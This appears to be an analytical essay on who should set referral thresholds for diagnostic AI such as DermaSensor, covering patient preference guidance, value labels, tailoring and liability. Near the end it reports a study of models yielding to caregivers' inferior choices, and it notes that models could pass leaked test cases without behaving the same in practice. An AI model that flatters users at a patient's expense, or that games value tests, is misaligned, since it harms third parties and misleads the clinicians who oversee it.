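The FDA has a formal route for evidence about how patients weigh benefits and risks. It published its current guidance, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle*, on 30 March 2026. According to *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the guidance replaces an August 2016 version and is clearer about scope and methods. The consultancy Exponent (2026) notes that the guidance now explicitly covers De Novo requests, the pathway DermaSensor used to reach the market.

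Submitting this evidence remains voluntary. According to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on patient preference information for devices*, the FDA doesn't consider it relevant to every device, but sees a benefit where patients' choices depend on personal preferences. Choosing a referral threshold seems to fit that description well.

In 2022, the European Medicines Agency endorsed a framework for preference studies from the PREFER research project. The International Council for Harmonisation, which develops common standards for drug regulators, has also taken up a general guideline on such studies, E22. Both bodies deal mainly with medicines, and diagnostic software comes under separate device rules.

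Neither the FDA's decision on DermaSensor nor NICE's guidance on DERM cites a study of how many false alarms patients would accept. DermaSensor's published results would be enough to design one. Researchers could ask patients to choose between acting on every positive result and ignoring scores of 1 and 2, which would miss 13 more cancers per 1,000 people but avoid 250 needless referrals. A choice experiment could then vary both numbers and the type of cancer, since most people would presumably mind a missed melanoma more than a missed basal cell carcinoma.

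### The "Values In the Model" label

*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (Kohane and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026) proposes another remedy, a label called "Values In the Model" that would show doctors and patients which priorities a medical AI system tends to follow. The paper is part of RAISE, a project on responsible AI in health care, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*

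One of their examples is a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each scan might recommend an MRI, while one shaped by an insurer might recommend waiting. Doctors could defend either recommendation, so neither would look like an error. The label would show whether a system tends towards intervention or caution, how it balances a patient's autonomy against preventing harm, and how much weight it gives to saving resources. Developers would have to state whether they had deliberately trained or instructed the system to favour particular interests.

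The rest of the label would come from tests. Researchers would write a large library of short cases in which values conflict, and ask patients, clinicians, insurers and others what they would do. They would then give the same cases to the AI and report how closely its choices matched each group's. A system might agree with most insurers but not with most patients. The aim is to describe the AI's tendencies without assuming that each case has one right answer. In one case, about feeding a young woman with anorexia against her will, clinicians split 47% to 53%, and 14 language models also disagreed with one another.

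Building that library and getting answers from so many groups would take a lot of work. Basu (2026) wrote in March that no empirical data existed to fill in the labels, and the early tests of language models' default values have used only small sets of cases. Published cases may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then do well on the test without behaving the same way in a clinic. Kohane and colleagues therefore want researchers to refresh the library regularly and hospitals to log what AI systems do in practice. A label could also go out of date with a software update, as DERM's would have when its specificity rose by more than 20 points.

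Matching a group's majority is also a poor guide for an individual, because patients differ so much. A choice between two reasonable treatments doesn't show how many false alarms a system produces for each cancer it finds. The developer of a device with a fixed cutoff could use existing test results to put that number on the label. The label would also have to state the cancer rate, because DermaSensor's figure rises from 16 to 42 when the rate falls from 14.2% to 6%.

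## Whose preferences the system should serve

A device with a fixed cutoff uses one judgement about harms for every patient. That judgement could come from patients, clinicians, the public or whoever pays for care, or the developer and its regulator. The choice matters most for people at intermediate risk. Almost everyone would want a lesion with a 30% chance of melanoma removed, but at 4% the decision depends on whose threshold the clinic uses.

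### The individual patient

The patient lives with the scar or the missed cancer, and patients' thresholds differ so much that any single one will be wrong for many of them. Birch and colleagues, who proposed the "risk-value" questionnaire, argue on these grounds that clinical AI can have no one-size-fits-all threshold. They compare six ways of using AI in breast screening:

| Pathway | What the AI provides | What the clinician does | Uses the patient's values? |
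|---|---|---|---|
| A | A probability | Reads the image and makes a recommendation that fits the patient's profile | Yes |
| B | A recommendation that fits the patient's profile | Reads the image and accepts or overturns it | Yes |
| C | A probability | Reads the image and makes a recommendation without knowing the patient's values | No |
| D | A recommendation from a fixed threshold | Reads the image and accepts or overturns it | No |
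| E | A recommendation from a fixed threshold | Nothing | No |
| F | A recommendation that fits the patient's profile | Nothing | Yes |

They favour A and B. Their objection to C shows that giving doctors the probability isn't enough, because a doctor may have to manage the uncertainty without knowing anything about the patient's values. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), a news article about the proposal, leaves out B, although it is the closest of the six to a system that applies a patient's own reward table under a doctor's supervision.

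Birch and colleagues also surveyed patient-advocacy groups in the United States. Most respondents accepted some role for AI if a human also read the image, which counts against E and F. Most also worried that a doctor or an algorithm would hide uncertainty from them, or deal with it without considering their values. The published article gives no percentages, and people who join advocacy groups may care more than most about having a say. Their answers support involving patients, but don't show how many false alarms they would accept.

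One objection is that patients, or the people who interpret their answers, may choose thresholds that make little sense. Stanford HAI suggests that a patient who dislikes treatment might have a threshold of 90% or higher. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, a 90% threshold means that a needless procedure is nine times as bad as a missed disease, which very few people would accept once they saw it in those terms. This is a better reason to show patients what a threshold means before using it than to replace their values with someone else's, since doctors and developers can make the same mistake.

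### Value-flexible AI and its critics

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made a similar argument about treatment in 2019. Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that used published research and training by oncologists at a New York hospital to rank cancer treatments by disease-free survival. A patient who would give up some months of life to avoid severe side effects might therefore find the most suitable treatment low on the list. McDougall warned that such systems could bring back paternalism, with the computer in place of the doctor. She wanted "value-flexible" AI, in which the patient's values determine the ranking, because she thought discussing those values after the system had ranked the options was not enough.

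The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused advice with decisions. DataEthics quotes him as saying that respect for autonomy requires involving patients in decision-making but not in evidence-based advice. His argument is convincing when the advice is a probability, because a patient's feelings about scars should not change an estimate that a lesion has a 12% chance of being melanoma. But ranking treatments requires deciding what makes one better than another, so the argument is less convincing when the advice is a ranked list.

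Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, accept much of this. Watson gave doctors its own list of recommendations, so a hospital could gradually move from consulting it to obeying it. They add that IBM's choice of disease-free survival made one contested goal of treatment the default. Companies also have a reason to choose goals that are easy to measure, which favors survival over goals like comfort at the end of life.

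Value-flexible systems could also damage the conversations they are meant to improve. Hatherley (2023) argues in *Data over dialogue* that machine learning is likely to weaken trust, understanding and communication between clinicians and patients. A clinic that has a patient's profile might stop asking what the patient wants, even after the patient's circumstances have changed. *Promoting Responsible Use of AI in African Healthcare* argues that in sub-Saharan Africa the loss would go beyond individual autonomy, because patients there exercise moral agency through relationships, and an isolated, seriously ill patient may have only the physician to relate to. On that view, even a recommendation that perfectly fits the patient's values could be a poor substitute for talking to a doctor.

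Researchers can measure whether conversations get worse. Studies of patient decision aids already examine value congruence, which is how well patients' choices match their stated values. Researchers could use the same measure to test whether patients' choices match their values better with a value-flexible system than without one.

### Clinicians

Doctors have seen advanced melanomas and infected surgical wounds, while most patients have to imagine them. Doctors are also responsible for the decision. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, physicians expected an AI recommendation to need a doctor's "stamp of approval". It seems unfair to hold doctors responsible for decisions based on values they had no part in choosing.

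However, experience mainly teaches doctors what happens to patients, and they can share that knowledge without choosing how much each outcome matters. Doctors also have their own interests, as Heckerman found with Pathfinder's pathologist. Hatherley cites a concern that medical AI will encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors protect themselves from lawsuits without helping patients. A doctor who fears being sued over a missed melanoma has a reason to use a lower threshold than the patient wants. Hatherley also warns that some clinicians will use AI as a "moral buffer", deferring to its output to avoid blame for a mistake.

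Macri and Roberts (2023), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, find that clinicians, developers and patients share many values but differ in emphasis. Clinicians' main concerns include liability and efficiency, while developers' include scale and commercial interests. Macri and Roberts conclude that patients' values should have priority. But the patient values they list, such as trust, privacy and compassion, are mostly about how clinics use AI, so they wouldn't settle a disagreement over a threshold.

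Clinicians also disagree widely, so it is unclear which clinicians' values a system would adopt. That disagreement gives patients some protection, because they can look for another doctor if they dislike one doctor's approach. Chandak and colleagues warn that a single language model, deployed unchecked, would spread its values to patients on a large scale. Clinicians' strongest claim is therefore to help set a default for patients who don't express a preference, with the reasons published so that others can challenge them.

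### The public and the payer

A patient with a low threshold can cost other people their place in the queue. Suppose that a patient puts the harm of a needless referral at 1 and the benefit of referring a melanoma at 49, which gives a threshold of 2%. Suppose also that each referral delays other patients' care and does them 1 unit of harm in total. The appointment is used up whether or not the patient has cancer, so the referral does more good than harm overall only when

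p × 49 > (1 − p) × 1 + 1,

which means that p must be above 4%. At a 3% risk, the patient gains 0.50 units on average from a referral, but other people lose 1.

If a referral does harm D to others, the threshold rises from H/(H + B) to (H + D)/(H + B). This is the best argument for giving the public a say, since neither the patient nor the doctor has much reason to think about D. The calculation assumes that one person's delay and another person's peace of mind can be put on the same scale, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide a way to do that. But a health service with limited appointments can't avoid the comparison, because it makes one whenever it sets referral rules.

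An insurer's interests differ from those of other patients. Insurers already use AI to automate decisions about authorising care, and Harvard Magazine reports that patients and clinicians have sued, arguing that opaque algorithms deny care unjustly. Kohane estimates that a 3% fall in authorisations across a whole system could redirect billions of dollars. The savings might pay for other people's treatment or become profit. A payer that raises the threshold to protect other patients should be able to show that those patients benefit.

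Basu explains that participants at the meeting that proposed the "Values In the Model" labels separated allocative values, which concern resources and business models, from individual-care values, such as a patient's tolerance of risk. A system could also keep the two separate. In the example, it could tell a patient with a 3% risk that their own values favour a referral but that the service's limit is 4% because appointments are scarce. The patient could then object to the limit or look for care elsewhere, instead of believing that the refusal was a medical judgement about their lesion.

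Even a public payer that cares only about health has to decide how to distribute it. Health economists often measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life. Versteegh's example compares two equally expensive treatments. One brings 0.1 QALYs to each of ten fairly healthy people, a total of 1, and the other brings 0.3 to each of three people in poor health, a total of 0.9. A payer maximising total QALYs would favour the first treatment, while one giving priority to the worst off would favour the second.

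### Patients' valuations or the public's?

Health economists have long argued about who should value states of ill health. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* notes that the British and Dutch agencies use the general public's preferences, while Sweden's dental and pharmaceutical benefits agency prefers those of patients. Some favor the public because it pays for the care, while others favor patients because they know what the illness is like.

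Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed the arguments in 82 articles. They noticed that many of the arguments for asking the public don't address who can best judge what an illness is like. Paying for health care may give people a right to decide how the money is spent, but it doesn't make them better judges of illness. They tentatively favour patients as judges because patients are better informed about their own condition. Patients often rate their condition as less bad than the public does, which would make treatments for it look less valuable, although some articles object that patients might exaggerate how bad their illness is to get treatment.

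The same division of labour makes sense for a diagnostic threshold. People with experience can say how bad a scar or a late diagnosis is, and the public can decide how many appointments to fund. But experience is a limited guide to missed cancers, because few people have had both a false alarm and a missed melanoma, and surveys can't include those who died of a missed melanoma.

*Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points out that the debate mixes up whose values to use with what people are valuing. Patients and members of the public can each be asked about their own current health or about an imagined condition. Comparing patients' ratings of their own health with the public's ratings of an imagined illness changes both the group and the question, so a difference in ratings may come from the question instead of the group.

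Versteegh and Brouwer (2016), in *Patient and general public preferences for health states*, suggest that guidelines could require one analysis using patients' preferences and another using the public's. For a diagnostic AI, this would show how often the choice between them affects decisions. If the public's preferences implied a risk threshold of 3% and patients' preferences implied 6%, the two thresholds would lead to different decisions only for lesions with a risk between those figures. The developer could count those lesions before anyone debated whose preferences to use.

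### One tested standard

The reasons for letting a developer or regulator set the threshold are mostly practical. A regulator can check the sensitivity and specificity of a single threshold before a device goes on sale. Doctors then know what a positive result means, and patients at different clinics get the same treatment for the same risk. According to Stanford University's lecture slides on medical AI, people sometimes prefer built-in thresholds because they seem simpler for clinicians.

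The slides connect this to an older debate in the philosophy of science. In 1956 Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Daniel Steel later argued that when accepting a hypothesis has practical consequences, the decision should depend partly on how bad each kind of error would be. A device that reports a 4% chance of melanoma follows Jeffrey's recommendation, but displaying "refer" means accepting a hypothesis on the patient's behalf, which requires someone's judgment of how bad each error would be.

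Technical expertise doesn't qualify developers and regulators to decide for everyone which preferences a system should serve. *Responsible use of AI and robotics in medicine*, a German article from January 2026, argues that whether to trade specificity for sensitivity is a value decision, not a technical question. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* reports a similar criticism of the European Union's AI Act by Thomas Ploug and co-authors, who argue that its risk-based rules overlook individual patients' preferences and leave patients with little power in the regulatory process.

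A standard developed in one place can also impose that place's preferences on another. Di Nucci and colleagues describe a study in Thailand in which Watson's recommendations agreed with those of local oncologists in 83% of cases. Part of the disagreement arose because the oncologists preferred non-American guidelines for some cancers, especially gastric cancer. In some South Korean studies, agreement was only around 40%. A tested system can therefore conflict with local judgement, though agreement rates alone don't establish which is right.

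A regulator could keep most of the benefits of a standard by standardising the probability instead of the threshold. The regulator would require good calibration and published sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds, such as 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The same test patients can supply all of these figures. The figures would be less certain for rare cancers, but a single cutoff already has this problem, since DermaSensor's main study included only 29 melanomas.

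### Preferences that are unsettled, changing or mistaken

Some patients have no settled view about how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms. Birch and colleagues would give them a sensible default, but that leaves open who chooses it. How a system asks can also influence the answer. Basu cites Allen, Levy and Wilkinson's warning that language models might steer patients towards certain values while the patients are still working out what they want. No default is neutral, but a clinic can tell patients what the default is and who chose it, and let them change it later.

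Some patients don't state their preferences. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review from October 2026, says that AI should not infer values from demographic data. Such guesses would often be wrong, because people in the same group differ so much. The case for guessing is stronger when a patient is unconscious and nobody can ask. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* reviewed 16 publications on using AI to predict these patients' preferences and found fewer arguments for it than against it, though the count doesn't measure how strong the arguments are.

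Illness can also change people's values. Jonker, Attema and colleagues (2016), in *Are Health State Valuations from the General Public Biased?*, found that people whose own health was as bad as the states they were rating, or worse, judged the losses to be about 30% smaller. If the same were true of needless excisions, H for the earlier patient (H = 0.04, B = 0.76) would fall to 0.028, and the threshold would fall from 5% to about 3.6%. But if experience also made missed cancers seem 30% less bad, the threshold would stay at 5%, because it depends only on the ratio of H to B.

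It isn't obvious whether the earlier or the later view should count. Helgesson and colleagues list kinds of adaptation that seem admirable, such as learning new skills, and others that seem regrettable, such as denial or lowered expectations. A patient who has come to terms with a disability may understand it better than a healthy person, or may have forgotten what full health was like. For a decision about a mole, the patient's present view seems the right starting point, because the patient has to consent now. The doctor can still describe how people who have lived with each outcome tend to feel about it.

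Preferences can also rest on factual mistakes. A patient may want every mole removed because they believe a missed melanoma is always fatal, or refuse a biopsy because they think it spreads cancer. The doctor should correct the belief and then ask again. *Are preferences over health states informed?* (Karimi, Brazier and Paisley, 2017) offers a way to check for one kind of mistake. Karimi and colleagues counted the public as informed if its expectations about an illness matched patients' experience in five areas of life: activities, enjoyment, independence, relationships and not being a burden. Researchers could do the same for false alarms by asking people how long they expect the worry to last and comparing their answers with how long it lasted for people who have had one.

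An AI system that adapts to whatever people say may adopt their mistakes. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tests this with simulated caregivers who ask a model for advice. Depending on the version, the caregiver presents an inferior option as the only one they can manage or as closely tied to their beliefs about responsible care. A model should usually respond to values, as in Basu's experiment, but here giving way to the caregiver could harm a patient who isn't the one talking. Calculating expected utility separately helps because the patient's values can change the utilities without changing the medical facts.

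Some patients will keep a false belief whatever the doctor tells them. A competent adult can still refuse an excision for a bad reason, but a doctor doesn't have to perform an unnecessary one because the patient demands it. A false belief that raises a patient's threshold for excision therefore calls for a different response from one that lowers it.

### Tailored care and equal care

Tailoring means that people with the same lesion may get different treatment. Suppose one patient has a 3% risk of cancer and a referral threshold of 2%, while another has a 5% risk and a threshold of 6%. A tailored system refers the first and not the second, although the second is more likely to have cancer. Each patient gets what they wanted if both understood the choice, but if only one appointment is available, it goes to the person with the lower risk.

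The difference is harder to defend if the second patient has a high threshold only because they can't afford a day off work. Their answer is a real preference given their circumstances, but a system that acts on it worsens an existing inequality. Asking why someone wants to avoid a referral would sometimes reveal a problem the clinic can solve, for example by offering an evening appointment.

A fixed threshold doesn't guarantee equal care either. Hatherley points out that diagnostic systems perform worse on patients with darker skin because public collections of skin images include too few images of them. If a system reports a 2% risk for a patient whose real risk is 6%, a threshold of 5% leads to the wrong decision whether the patient or the manufacturer chose it. Developers need to fix such errors in the probabilities, since no one's preferences can correct them.

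Communities may also want different defaults. Harvard Magazine reports that when Kohane was asked whether ethical codes for medical AI would have to vary by ZIP code, he replied that models can and should be adjusted to reflect local differences. A local default might suit more people than a national one, but people within a community differ so much that it would still need an override. A poor area could also end up with a high threshold simply because it has few dermatologists.

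### Three designs

A clinic could show the probability and let the patient and clinician decide, adjust the threshold to each patient, or set a default that patients can override.

| | Show the probability | Adjust the threshold | Default with an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A conversation with each patient | A questionnaire beforehand and a check of the result | Little, except when someone wants to depart from the default |
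| Evidence | Good calibration, and proof that patients understand the risk | Good calibration at every threshold in use, and stable answers that convert correctly into thresholds | Sensitivity and specificity at the default, and data on who overrides it |
| Liability rules | The clinician answers for the decision, as with other tests | A rule for who answers if the profile or the conversion is wrong | Protection for clinicians who depart from the default for a recorded reason |

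Showing the probability gives patients the most control, if the clinician discusses it with them. Without that conversation, this design turns into pathway C. Macri and Roberts offer a five-part guide, in which the clinician considers whether to use the AI, checks that the patient understands the illness, asks about their values, reviews the options and agrees on a decision with them. They had not tried the guide in practice when they published it. *Can health technologies be “care optimizers”?*, published in March 2026, adds that decision support can itself lead clinicians to manage risk across a population, which may not suit the care of an individual patient.

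Adjusting the threshold applies each patient's values consistently, even when the doctor is in a hurry, but it also depends most on the quality of the questions. An answer that is wrong by a factor of three can change a 5% threshold to about 14% without the patient or doctor noticing. Telling the patient how many needless excisions the threshold implies would catch many of these errors.

A default with an override is the easiest to introduce, but many people will accept the default, and clinicians may be afraid to depart from it. A white paper from the MPS Foundation says that frontline clinicians are wary of AI's effect on their decisions, their licences and their patients. A patient's values may give a doctor good reason to override a recommendation, but Yu and colleagues noted in 2024 that legal scholars were still working out who would be liable. A doctor who respected a patient's high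 threshold could look careless if the patient turned out to have melanoma.

Good records would help in all three designs. The October 2026 review of surgical decisions recommends recording the risk estimate and its limits, the alternatives discussed and the reason for the decision. For a skin lesion, the note might say that the chance of melanoma was 4%, that the patient understood this risk, and that they chose to have the lesion photographed in three months because of a history of painful scarring. A court or a colleague could then tell whether the clinician had respected the patient's wishes or overlooked a risk.

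A busy clinic would probably do best to use a default threshold and hold conversations with patients whose decision depends on their values. Suppose reasonable thresholds run from 2% to 20% and, of 1,000 lesions, 600 have a risk below 2%, 100 are above 20% and 300 fall in between. Talking to every patient for five minutes would take about 83 hours, while talking only to the middle group would take 25. The other patients could still ask for a conversation, and the clinic would have to publish how it chose the range.

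### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Several of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could check, such as whether a patient's profile stays the same from month to month, whether doctors use it, and whether patients with low thresholds lengthen the queue. So far, the evidence on AI and shared decisions is limited. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, from October 2026, describes a review of 39 publications on AI in collaborative care planning, which were too varied to combine into one estimate of the AI's effect. In a second review, of 26 studies, patients often found AI decision aids understandable and useful, while clinicians worried about outdated information, bias and over- or undertreatment. The paper concludes that the evidence justifies cautious interest, but not a general claim that AI improves shared decision-making.

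In a trial of tailored thresholds, value congruence, the number of procedures and later regret, alongside the number of cancers found, would be more useful measures than survival or cancers alone. Tailoring changes a decision only when the patient's risk falls between the default threshold and their own. Suppose the default is 5%, 1,000 patients have a threshold of 2%, and 100 of them have a risk between the two, with an average of 3%. Tailoring would lead to 100 more referrals and about 3 more melanomas found, so a trial would need to be very large to detect an effect on survival. Patients with high thresholds should also have slightly more missed cancers under tailoring, because they chose to accept that risk in return for fewer procedures. If the trial counted only cancers, following these patients' wishes would look like a failure.

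Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same evidence. A trial could measure how much a referral delays other people, but not whether that delay matters more than one patient's peace of mind. It also could not establish whether two people with the same risk are entitled to the same treatment, or whether a healthy person's fear of an illness should count for more than the experience of someone who has adapted to it. But some of these conflicts depend on circumstances. If a clinic has enough appointments for everyone who wants one, seeing a patient with a 2% threshold delays no one else, and the public has a much weaker claim to overrule that patient.
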